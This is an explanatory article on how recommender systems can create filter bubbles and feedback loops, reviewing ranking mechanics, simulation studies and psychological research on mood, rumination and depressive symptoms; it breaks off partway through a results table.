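# Filter bubbles and feedback loops in recommender systems, and their effects on mood and mental health

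## What filter bubbles, echo chambers and feedback loops are

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. The Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and TikTok's For You page all use recommender systems. The predictions are based largely on what people did before, and critics have long worried that this narrows what each person sees. A related worry is that someone in a low mood may linger on sad or hopeless material, receive more of it, and feel worse. Writers discussing these worries often use the terms filter bubble, echo chamber, rabbit hole and feedback loop as if they meant the same thing.

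### How a recommender works

Companies keep the details of their recommender systems secret, but the outline is public. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and finds that the large platforms use much the same sequence of steps.

Filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 candidates. A slower and more accurate model predicts how likely this particular user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it or keep watching it. Such responses are engagement signals, meaning behaviour the system learns from; skips, replays and searches count too. In its simplest form, the system adds the predictions up into one score:

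score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a probability, and each w is a weight that reflects how much the company values that kind of response. The system sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order so that one topic does not fill the top of the list, and shows the result. It logs what the user does next, and that log becomes training data for later predictions.

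Suppose a company gives a like a weight of 1 and a full viewing a weight of 2. A comedy clip with a 10% chance of a like and a 30% chance of a full viewing scores 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. A sad clip about a break-up, with chances of 4% and 50%, scores 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04. The sad clip ranks first, even though the user is less likely to press "like" on it, and the score doesn't measure how the user feels afterwards. Real formulas have more terms, including penalties for things like low-quality news. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no platform ranks on engagement alone.

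According to a guide to feed algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies would like to predict what people enjoy, but they rarely ask them, so they use engagement, such as likes, comments or time spent, as a proxy. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, which lets it measure how long the user was willing to watch each one. The system that X (formerly Twitter) published in January 2026 uses the architecture of a chatbot's language model, but it still ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

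### The terms and their history

In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) trace fears about self-reinforcing media back to at least the 1950s, decades before the web. They cite the novelist Philip K. Dick's "homeostatic newspaper" and the "Daily Me", a fully personalised news package that Nicholas Negroponte of MIT imagined.

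An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether through algorithms, friends or their own choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the phrase in 2001 and was mainly concerned with choice. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) described websites where readers ticked the topics they wanted in a personal newscast. In it, he also pictured millions of Americans choosing, without any recommender, to get their politics mostly from the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh and similar outlets. He expected them to become more extreme, because like-minded people who talk mainly to one another tend to end up with stronger versions of their original views.

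A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content that results from automatic personalisation. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term and made it the title of a 2011 book. In an interview that The Marginalian published as *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser called it "the personal universe of information that you live in online" and complained that the filtering happens mostly out of sight. As an example, he said that he and a friend had compared their Google search results and found them almost entirely different, though neither had asked for that. The journalist Jacob Weisberg tried something similar with five people a month later and found only minor differences. Filter bubbles differ from the example of Sunstein's radio listeners in their cause. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* explains that an echo chamber can have any cause, while a filter bubble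 comes mainly from ranking algorithms, without any active choice by the user.

A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that gradually leads a user from ordinary material to something narrower and more intense. In a harmless example from Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, a person watches videos about taking up jogging and then receives recommendations for ultramarathon videos.

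A feedback loop is the cycle in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. Say a user replays two sad clips after a break-up. The system logs the replays and puts five sad clips in the next batch. With more on offer, the user watches four, and the log now points to a stronger taste for sadness than the user had a day earlier. A loop like this can produce a filter bubble or a rabbit hole. It can also level off early, because the user gets bored or the system reserves room for other topics. Stray and colleagues point out that television editors who chase ratings also create a feedback loop, though a slower one.

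Researchers complain that the first three terms are too loose to test. Pariser's book defines the filter bubble as a "unique universe of information for each of us". *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a later definition by Michiels and colleagues, which is a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. The two definitions can disagree about who is in a bubble. Two users with broad feeds that have nothing in common are in bubbles only by Pariser's definition, while a million users whose feeds all shrink to the same football clips are in one only by the newer definition.

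According to *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), media scholars use "echo chamber" for what information retrieval researchers call a "filter bubble". In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen reserves "echo chamber" for groups that actively discredit outside voices, not those that merely fail to hear them.

The definitions change the findings, and two reports on YouTube from a team at New York University seem to contradict each other because the team changed what it meant by "rabbit hole". In an early account for Brookings, the team counted a user as being in a rabbit hole only if the recommendations became both unusually narrow and more extreme than 95% of all those in the study. Just 14 of 527 users qualified, and the team reported that YouTube did not lead most people down rabbit holes. Four years later, in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and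 Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) reported strong evidence of "content rabbit holes" in a larger sample of 1,639 users. This term meant that YouTube recommends videos similar to the one the user is watching. The team now used "radicalization pathways" for recommendations that become narrower and more extreme over time, and found no evidence of those on average.

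Studies disagree about whether social media contain echo chambers. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies, of which 76 supported the idea, 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. Differences in method explained much of the disagreement. Studies of how users cluster on a platform tended to find echo chambers, while surveys of everything a person reads and watches tended not to. The Reuters Institute argues that data from a single platform can never establish an echo chamber, because the same person may also get news elsewhere, such as from the BBC.

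Stray and colleagues propose setting the three terms aside and studying the loop itself by measuring what a user engages with, what the system shows, and what the user thinks. They count emotions as part of what the user thinks, so the approach applies to mental health as well as politics.

### Mood, wellbeing, symptoms and illness

"Mental health" covers several things that researchers measure differently. Mood is how a person feels at the moment, and it can change within minutes. Studies usually ask people to rate it on a scale from unhappy to happy. Wellbeing is broader and changes more slowly. It includes how satisfied people are with their lives and how often they feel good or bad.

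Questionnaires measure depressive symptoms by scoring signs of depression over days or weeks. On one common questionnaire, the PHQ-9, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or little interest in doing things, for a total score from 0 to 27. Clinicians often look more closely at scores of 10 or more, but a high score is not a diagnosis. To diagnose major depression, a clinician looks for at least five symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, along with real distress or difficulty in daily life. The clinician also has to consider other explanations.

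So an experiment in which a sad video lowers people's mood for ten minutes has measured something real, but a long way from illness.

### The four links

For a recommender to harm mental health through a feedback loop, four things must all be true.

1. The system narrows exposure. Exposure is what a platform actually shows a user, as distinct from what the user seeks or likes. Researchers often measure the narrowing as saturation, the share of a feed that one topic takes up. Here the topic has to be one that bears on mood; a feed full of football does not count.
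2. Mood steers choice. People in a low mood must engage more with material that matches it, a tendency called mood-congruent choice. If sad people mostly look for comedy, the loop pushes the other way.
3. Content changes mood. The material must leave people feeling worse than they would have felt with a more varied feed.
4. Repeated changes in mood become lasting symptoms. Most bad moods pass, so this needs evidence of its own, over weeks or months.

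The first three links correspond to the three causal arrows in the model of Stray and colleagues. A company's engineers directly control only the first. The others depend on human psychology and on everything else in a person's life.

A feedback loop's effect depends on how strong its links are, so a loop can be real and still do very little. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the first three links passes on 30% of any change. A dip in mood then returns at 2.7% of its original size (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and even if the loop repeats forever, the dip deepens by less than 3% in total. At 80% per link, about half of the dip returns each time, and the total roughly doubles. Real links are less regular than this and surely differ from person to person.

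In public debate, people often present evidence for one link as evidence for all four. The usual example is the test-account audit, a study that uses automated or researcher-controlled accounts to see what a platform recommends. If an account lingers on sad videos and its feed fills with them, that is good evidence for the first link. The result can't be evidence for or against the other three, because an automated account has no mood. In 2023, Stray and colleagues judged that each of their three arrows probably exists in some form, though the effects may be small and depend on context. They also judged that the studies' measures differed too much for anyone to combine the findings into a complete loop.

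### How to read the studies

Much of the evidence is correlational. A survey might find that teenagers who watch more sad videos have more depressive symptoms. The videos may have caused the symptoms, the symptoms may have drawn the teenagers to the videos, or something else, such as trouble at home, may have caused both. In a feedback loop, the first two explanations are both true, which makes them very hard to separate by observation.

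Records of behaviour help only partly. In a data donation, real users hand over their viewing or listening records, which show what they played but not whether the algorithm or the user was responsible. Similarly, Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that researchers who track a panel of users see what people clicked but not what the system offered them.

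Experiments deal with this by assigning people to conditions at random, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers changed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), for instance, switched a feed algorithm on for users who had been reading posts in time order and off for users who had been on the algorithmic feed. A later difference between the groups is an effect of the switch. But few experiments last long enough to test the fourth link.

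To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers express them in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores in a group, and the effect of an experiment in these units is:

effect = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ SD

An effect of 0.1 SD is below 0.2, the usual threshold for a "small" effect in psychology. If PHQ-9 scores in a group have an SD of 5 points, 0.1 SD is half a point on the 27-point scale, too little to notice in a friend. If you pick one person at random from each of two groups that differ by 0.1 SD, the person from the worse-off group will have the worse score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A study needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so a null result from an experiment with 200 people is only weak evidence against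 such an effect.

In correlational studies, which use the same unit differently, 0.1 usually means that people who are one SD higher in, say, daily viewing time score 0.1 SD higher on symptoms. Viewing time then accounts for about 1% of the variation in symptoms, and some or all of that may not be causal.

A small average effect can still matter when very many people are exposed. If 10% of a population scores above a cut-off for depressive symptoms and everyone's score worsens by 0.1 SD, the share above the cut-off rises to about 12%, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. In a country with ten million teenagers, that is nearly 200,000 more teenagers above the cut-off. An average can also hide an uneven effect. The average would be 0.1 SD if every user got worse by that amount, or if one user in ten got worse by a full SD and the rest were unaffected.

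## How learning from past behaviour narrows recommendations

A recommender system has data only on the items it showed. If it never shows a user cooking videos, its log has no record of the user finishing or skipping one, and so contains no evidence that the user would have enjoyed them.

An early error about a user's interests can last. For example, a crude recommender might drop a topic once a user skips its first two videos. Among users who would finish half of all cooking videos, one in four would skip the first two by chance (0.5 × 0.5). The recommender would then stop showing them cooking videos, so it would collect no further data to correct its estimate.

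### A loop with two topics

Narrowing can also happen without bad luck. Suppose a user finishes 60% of the videos on topic A and 50% of those on topic B. All videos are the same length, and skipped videos add no watch time. The feed starts with equal numbers of each, and after every round the recommender sets each topic's share of the next round in proportion to its watch time.

Out of 100 videos in the first round, the user finishes 30 from A and 25 from B. A's share of the watch time is 30 ÷ 55, so A gets 54.5% of the second round. The same thing happens again from this higher starting point, and A gets 59% of the third. In general:

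odds of A in the next round = odds of A in this round × (0.6 ÷ 0.5)

The odds, meaning A's share of the feed divided by B's, start at 1 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. They reach 6.2 after 10 rounds, when A fills 86% of the feed, and 38 after 20 rounds, when A fills 97%. The user's taste hasn't changed, and they would still finish half of any B videos the feed showed them.

The rule goes wrong because it treats B's low watch time as a sign of low interest, when much of it comes from showing B less. If the recommender divided watch time by the number of videos shown, it would get 60% for A and 50% for B every round, and shares in proportion to those figures would stay at about 55% and 45%. Even with exact figures, though, a recommender that always picked the topic with the higher one would show only A.

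A common remedy is exploration, which means showing some items regardless of their predicted appeal in order to collect data on them. Say the recommender fills 10% of the slots evenly at random and counts the results along with the rest. If x is A's share of the feed, it stops changing when

x = 0.9 × 0.6x ÷ (0.6x + 0.5(1 − x)) + 0.05

The solution is about 0.77, so A settles near 77%.

| | A's share without exploration | A's share with 10% random slots |
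|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 5 rounds | 71% | 66% |
| After 10 rounds | 86% | 73% |
| After 20 rounds | 97% | 77% |

Random slots help mostly because the recommender learns from them. If it ignored the results, A would take over all the other slots and the feed would settle at 95% A. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since real feeds have rules that limit repetition and thousands of topics. They don't predict how fast a TikTok feed fills with one topic, which researchers have measured with test accounts.

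### Algorithmic confounding

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gave the name "algorithmic confounding" to the underlying problem, which occurs when a platform learns from behaviour that its own recommendations influenced, without accounting for that influence. A click depends on both what the user likes and what the system offered, and the log of clicks does not separate the two.

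The same problem distorts tests of new systems. Engineers often test a recommender on old logs by checking how well it predicts what users went on to choose. This favours systems that resemble the one running when the logs were recorded. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose data researchers widely use. MovieLens recommends by collaborative filtering, which means suggesting what people with similar histories chose, so other collaborative filtering systems will probably do well on its data.

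A simulation tested the effects of repeated learning on 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user picked one, guided by its place in the list and an imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it. The simulation compared four simple recommenders with a random one and an "ideal" one based on users' true tastes. The recommenders learned only once, after 50 steps, in one condition and at every step after the tenth in the other.

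The outcome was how much similar users overlapped, measured by the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = items that both users chose ÷ items that at least one of them chose

Two people who have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, score 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the team subtracted the overlap that the same pairs had under ideal recommendations.

When the recommenders learned only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then came back down. When they kept learning, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one. It continued to rise with further rounds, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who enjoyed their choices least tended to have converged the most. The difference between the two conditions suggests that the feedback loop, rather than personalisation itself,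 caused the excess overlap.

These were simple algorithms in a small artificial world. In one replication, *T-RECS* (2021) used its general simulation tool to recreate the study from its published description, ran 400 trials per recommender instead of ten, and got similar results.

T-RECS then added creators who respond to their audience, which the original left out. Each simulated creator began with a wide range of material and moved towards whatever had just attracted users. Creators ended up making a narrower range of things under every recommender, including the one that chose at random. On a real platform, the supply of content could therefore narrow even if the ranking were neutral.

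### Individual and collective diversity

Chaney and colleagues measured whether users became more like one another, whereas the two-topic example is about the variety that a single person gets. These measures can move in opposite directions, which causes much of the disagreement among simulation studies.

Researchers commonly measure variety with entropy or the Gini coefficient. If pᵢ is the share of topic i, entropy is

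H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feed split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split evenly among four has 2 bits. In the example without exploration, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.58 after 10 rounds and to 0.17 after 20. With exploration, it settles at 0.77 bits.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, runs the other way: a high value means low diversity. For n items with counts w₁ to wₙ and an average count of w̄, it is

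G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| ÷ (2n²w̄)

It is 0 if every item gets the same attention and close to 1 if one item out of many gets all of it. With only two topics it can't exceed 0.5, and the feed in the example reaches 0.36 after 10 rounds.

Either measure can describe one person or a whole population. For example, four people might each play ten songs, one playing only folk, one only jazz, one only metal and one only pop. Each person's entropy is 0, but the group's is 2 bits. If a recommender then leads the first three to give half their plays to pop, the entropy of each of those three rises to 1 bit, while the group's falls to 1.55 bits because pop now has 25 of the 40 plays.

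Individual diversity can also fall while group diversity rises. If all four people divide their time equally between pop and jazz, each has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the group. A recommender that steers each person into a different single genre lowers individual entropy to 0 and raises the group's to 2 bits. This second case is closer to what most people mean by a filter bubble.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in simulated shopping in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They started from the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years, using seven recommenders that were retrained every month. At each purchase, a simulated customer took a recommended product with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose without a recommendation.

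As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, so people spread their purchases more evenly. Across all customers, however, purchases generally became more concentrated. This effect was strongest with LightGCN, a method that learns from the network of who bought what. It recommended only the 20 most popular product categories, and the average overlap between customers rose by 110%. Accurate prediction doesn't necessarily lead to concentration, though. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven recommenders, evened out individual purchases the most and reduced the overlap between customers by 33%, while collective diversity was about the same at full adoption as at zero adoption.

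Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity mostly reflects repeated purchases of a few popular items. They computed each person's Gini coefficient only over products that the person had bought, so someone who buys two products equally often scores 0, the same as someone who buys 50 products equally often. The coefficient measures how evenly people spread their purchases across those products, but gives little indication of how many products they buy.

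A follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added music listening data from Last.fm and tracked the measures month by month. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations again tended to have more even consumption. But within each simulation, individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate, including among heavy users of recommendations, who had started with more diverse consumption.

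Both findings can be true because one compares users with different habits and the other compares users with their own past. The second comparison is the relevant one for the newer definition of a filter bubble, although the study measured what users consumed, not everything the system showed them.

It is less clear that the recommender caused the decline. The adoption rates in the study include zero, at which users ignore recommendations completely. When simulated users choose without recommendations, 40% of their options come from what they have consumed most before and another 40% from what is popular with everyone. This rule creates a feedback loop even without a recommender. If it caused much of the decline, one would expect to see a decline at every adoption rate.

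The collective results also depended on the setting. On Amazon, the SpectralCF recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, the changes were mild. ItemKNN, an old, simple method that suggests items similar to those a user already chose, increased both individual and collective diversity there.

Generative recommenders, a newer technology, may narrow recommendations less than older systems do. A generative recommender gives every item a short code and recommends items by writing out their codes piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two such systems with two older ones over 15 rounds of recommendation, choice and relearning. Language models simulated 5,000 users shopping for office products and 20,000 shopping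 for toys. The generative systems generally kept each user's recommendations broader and made users converge more slowly.

The codes they produced still became more concentrated as the feedback loop ran. Codes built from patterns of who chose what led to more narrowing than codes built from the meaning of the items, possibly because those patterns also reflect popularity. Larger models could still recommend more of the niche items.

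### When tastes change too

In the two-topic example and in Chaney's simulation, the user's taste stands still and only the feed or the choices change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if seeing an item also changes how much the user wants it. They write μₜ(a) for the user's interest in item a at step t, with positive numbers for interest and negative ones for dislike. To measure how far the user has moved from the start, they combine the changes for all items into one distance:

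‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

The loop is *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to exceed any limit eventually, even if it sometimes shrinks. It is *strongly degenerate* if the distance is certain to grow towards infinity and stay large.

The model's interest values correspond to ordinary behaviour through the probability of a click, which in the simulations is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest in an item. An interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 5 means 99%. Under strong degeneracy, the user ends up almost certain to click on some items or almost certain to ignore them.

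The paper then gives conditions under which repeatedly showing an item causes degeneracy. For weak degeneracy, it is enough, apart from a technical condition, that above some level interest always has some chance of rising, and below that level it always has some chance of falling. This requirement is so weak that even an interest that drifts up and down at random, with no reinforcement, meets it.

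Strong degeneracy also requires that liking something leads to liking it more. Once interest is high enough, it must rise on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, and once it is low enough, it must fall in the same way. The steps must also have a maximum size.

A simpler version of the model shows how much depends on this:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If b is 0 and interest starts at 1, a k of 0.1 raises interest to 2.6 after ten showings, and the growth keeps accelerating. With a k of −0.1, interest falls to 0.35 and continues towards zero. A user who tires of a topic therefore avoids this kind of degeneracy, however often the topic appears. Whether interest grows without limit depends on whether k is positive for a given person and type of content. Jiang and colleagues prove what happens in each case but have no data on how common each one is.

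If interest in an item reinforces itself, a recommender that keeps showing the item can only change how quickly degeneracy occurs. Even random recommendations eventually lead to it. The team looked at three features of the recommender's design.

A recommender's accuracy is one factor in how quickly it drives a user's interests to extremes. In one simulation, the system showed a user five of 100 available items at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and ignoring the item moved it by the same amount in the other direction. If that amount is 0.01 and the starting interest is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.0046 per showing, which makes the next click more likely. A recommender given the user's exact interests drove them to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn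 them by trial and error. A recommender that chose items at random was slowest, and all the others quickly narrowed to about five items.

Exploration had a less straightforward effect than in the two-topic example. Adding a little random noise to the all-knowing recommender's scores made the narrowing worse, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew faster than that of the initial favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing.

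The last feature is a growing pool of items. If the system fills five slots at every step from a fixed catalogue, at least one item must come up infinitely often. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, the system can limit how often the user sees any one item. Growth alone is not enough, since the all-knowing recommender ignored new items and still degenerated. An algorithm that tried every new item first stayed stable even when the catalogue grew more slowly.

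A constant supply of new videos does not necessarily keep a platform's recommendations from narrowing. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, such as videos about heartbreak. A platform can offer a new heartbreak video every minute and stay within that category, so a limit on repeating videos does not limit the topic.

The model has one user and treats all items as unrelated, an acknowledged limitation. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this contradicts collaborative filtering, which depends on similarities between users and between items. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical paper by Kalimeris and colleagues, avoids the problem by analysing one widely used type of collaborative filtering. It warns that a system could come to show someone mostly objectionable videos, and that the person might start to seek them out.

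Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users whose opinions move as they watch. Opinions and videos both have a position between −1 and 1. Users watch for longer when a video takes their side, and longer viewing pulls them closer to it:

new opinion = λ × [w × video + (1 − w) × current opinion] + (1 − λ) × initial opinion

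Here w is the fraction of the video the user watches, and λ is how easily the user is influenced. The recommender learns from likes and watch time, and also promotes videos that are popular across all users.

When Davidson and Ye made this recommender stick more strictly to the content with the best scores, a mostly moderate population became more extreme, by about 69% on their measure at the stricter settings. A population that started out polarised moved slightly closer together. Polarisation also depended heavily on the balance between personal history and general popularity. It rose when personal history had more weight and fell when general popularity did, because a single moderate video then reached everyone. Greater similarity between feeds, which Chaney and colleagues had treated as a harm, reduced polarisation here.

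The size of these effects is unreliable. The main simulations set λ to 0.9, so a user who has always been at 0.2 and meets a video at 0.8 will watch 69% of it and move to 0.57, an implausibly large change of opinion from one video. Davidson and Ye repeated the simulations with λ at 0.2, which would move the same user only to 0.28, and saw similar patterns with much smaller effects. They also point out that their formula makes everyone watch about half of any neutral video, whatever their opinion.

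### What simulations cannot show

All of these results hold only if people behave as the programmers assumed. A simulation can show that a loop is possible and which assumptions it depends on, but not how strong it is on any real platform.

The studies are also hard to combine. *T-RECS* reviews 14 simulation studies and finds that each used its own measures, and that those about filter bubbles also used their own definitions. Rebuilding earlier simulations meant guessing at details that the papers left out. *T-RECS* also warns that errors in such code can go unnoticed because the program still runs but produces wrong numbers.

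Most of these models are also hard to relate to real time because a "round" has no fixed length. Ten rounds could represent an evening or a year. In the simulations by Chaney's and Yang's teams, users must choose something in every round, so they can't get bored and close the app. None of these simulated users has a mood, though other researchers have built a model that adds one.

Researchers rarely compare recommenders by running them on real people for many rounds. Yang and colleagues explain that such a study is hard to control or repeat at scale, because each algorithm keeps changing the environment in which people give their next responses.

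### The amplification paradox

Research on YouTube shows most clearly how much the assumptions about users matter. Several audits found that test accounts that kept following recommendations got increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. Yet studies of real people's browsing found that they mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as links on other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) asks why an algorithm that favours extreme content doesn't drive people to consume it.

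One model has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, ranging from far left to far right. Extreme items appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. In each round, the recommender offers a user 20 items based on what the ten users with the most similar histories chose.

First, the team had users pick at random from the system's recommendations, much as an automated account does. Wherever these users started, the share of extreme items in their recommendations grew. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 rounds. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the drift from picking at random was modest.

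Then the team let users choose according to their tastes. Users who began in the centre now rarely received extreme items and rarely chose them. On average, users from each starting point did not consume more extreme content than they would have picked from the full catalogue without a recommender. This is because items a user passes over never enter that user's history, so the system matches the user with others who also passed over them and offers fewer such items.

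Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits are weak evidence of how common rabbit holes are unless the test accounts choose content roughly as people do. They add that the model depends on few people wanting the content, not on the content being political, so the same would apply to videos about Japanese carpentry.

The paper tests only one set of values and compares its model to an existence proof. The model shows that the two kinds of finding can both be true, but it doesn't show that this is what happens on YouTube. It also keeps tastes fixed, so it can't rule out the kind of loop Jiang and colleagues describe, in which watching something creates a taste for it.

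Applying the result to mental health raises a further problem, because the protection comes from users turning down what they don't want. It disappears for someone who wants the material, as a person in a low mood may want sad videos. The model counts a topic as amplified only if people consume more of it than they would have chosen for themselves, so a feed that gives an unhappy user as much distressing material as that user would have picked counts as neutral, even if the material makes the user feel worse.

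## How mood steers choices and content changes mood

Psychologists disagree about whether people in a low mood are drawn to sad material or turn it down.

### Matching a mood or repairing it

If people tend to choose content that matches their mood, known as mood-congruent choice, someone who feels lonely might linger on a video about loneliness because it fits what they are already thinking about. Under the rival account, mood repair, people who feel bad look for something to cheer them up, so the lonely person would choose a comedy. A recommender that learns from watch time could amplify either habit.

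The largest study in favour of mood repair, *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues, 2016), is about everyday activities in general. It used a phone app to follow the moods and activities of more than 28,000 people for an average of 27 days. People who felt bad were more likely to move on to activities that raise mood, such as sport, while those who felt good were more likely to take on useful but unpleasant jobs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Good Mood Is a Good Motivator*, someone who feels particularly upbeat on a Sunday morning is about 30% more likely to clean their home that afternoon than someone who feels particularly unhappy. *Savoring the present* groups this result with theories in which low mood itself motivates people to try to feel better.

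How people spend their time is only a rough guide to what they watch. An unhappy person may well put off cleaning and pick up a phone, but that doesn't tell us whether they then choose something funny or something sad.

Some of the clearest evidence that people choose sad material comes from research on depression. In *Sad as a Matter of Choice*, Millgram, Joormann and colleagues (2015) showed 61 female students ten sad, ten happy and ten neutral pictures. About half had a diagnosis of depression or dysthymia, a long-lasting form of low mood. The students saw each picture for two seconds, then pressed one key to see it again or another to see a black screen for the same length of time.

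The depressed students chose to see an average of 5.43 of the ten sad pictures again, compared with 3.62 for the others (a difference of roughly 0.55 SD). Both groups chose nearly all the happy pictures (9.67 and 9.86), and the sad pictures made both groups equally sad. The depressed students also said they wanted to feel happy far more than sad, though the gap was smaller than in the other group.

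So the depressed students were less inclined to avoid sadness, but they didn't prefer it to happiness. In effect, they skipped 46% of the sad pictures, while the other students skipped 64%. This difference could still affect recommendations, because a skip is an engagement signal. But the students never had to choose between a sad picture and a happy one, as a person with limited time does on a video app.

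The difference remained when Millgram and colleagues controlled for how sad and happy each student felt at the time. Because the students' current mood didn't explain the difference, the result is not strictly mood-congruent choice. A more lasting feature of depression may be responsible, possibly a wish for feelings that fit one's view of oneself. When Arens and Stangier (2020) offered people a choice of music in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, depressed participants who picked a sad piece tended to say that it made them feel like themselves, rather than that it made them feel good.

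The pattern also seems to last. *Motivations for Happiness or Sadness in Depression* (2018), by much the same team, followed 102 students from an ordinary part of the semester into exams. Those who had depression at the start consistently wanted happiness less and sadness more than the others.

### Rumination

Rumination means repeatedly going over the same negative thoughts. Millgram, Mizrahi Lakan and colleagues report in *Choosing to Avoid the Positive* that people with major depression ruminate more than others and are also more likely to distract themselves from pleasant things. Psychologists have long suspected that rumination and low mood sustain each other, because a bad mood brings up bad memories, which make the mood worse.

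A feed could supply the same kind of material as rumination. Someone ruminating about a break-up has to come up with each thought, but a video app can show them the next reminder without any effort on their part.

Research on adolescents offers some support. According to Simply Psychology's *Social Media Content Choices & Depressive Symptoms*, Brimmel, Bijttebier and Eggermont asked 157 Belgians aged 14 to 19 what social media content they would choose when happy and when sad. Those who said they would choose sad content when sad had more depressive symptoms. Those who tended to ruminate on sad content also had more symptoms, while those who tended to distract themselves from it had fewer. Intending to choose happy content when happy did not appear to protect against depressive symptoms.

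This was a single survey, so it can't show whether the choices or the symptoms came first. It also asked about intentions, and a teenager who says they would watch something sad may choose something else in practice. Teenagers with depression may also find it easier to picture being sad.

### What people read and how they feel

The third link, from content to mood, is easy to demonstrate in a laboratory. *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, a review, lists films, stories and music among the things that reliably change mood. It also points out that experimenters usually present such material without varying its amount or intensity. They can be confident that a sad film lowers mood, but they can't tell how much more a feed with 30% sad videos would lower it than a feed with 10%.

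In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) examined whether mood affects the content people choose and whether that content affects their mood. They ran four studies with 1,145 adults in total. In study 1, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days and then submitted their browsing history. In study 2, 447 people did the same for 30 minutes on one day.

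The researchers downloaded the text of each page and scored it with a word list in which volunteers had rated thousands of words from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). A page's negative score is the share of its words with a rating of 0.25 or below, such as "despise" and "danger":

negative score = strongly negative words ÷ all words

A 1,000-word page with 31 such words scores 0.031, which was about the average. A separate positive score counts words rated 0.75 or above, such as "delicious".

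This method ignores context, so "out of danger" adds as much to the negative score as "in danger". Its scores still agreed fairly well with the ratings that 100 people gave a set of pages. For negativity, the agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a small language model that the team also tried. Agreement on positivity was weaker for both.

Participants also filled in nine questionnaires on depression, anxiety, compulsive behaviour and other problems, and the researchers combined the answers into an overall symptom score. People who read more negative text tended to have more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.127 in study 1 and 0.138 in study 2. Negative text therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. The association was no stronger for anxiety and depression than for social withdrawal or compulsive behaviour, so it is hard to tell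 from the negativity of someone's browsing which problems they have.

In Kelly and Sharot's research, 164 people in study 1 and 400 in study 2 rated their mood before and after each session. The table shows the two links in standard deviations.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
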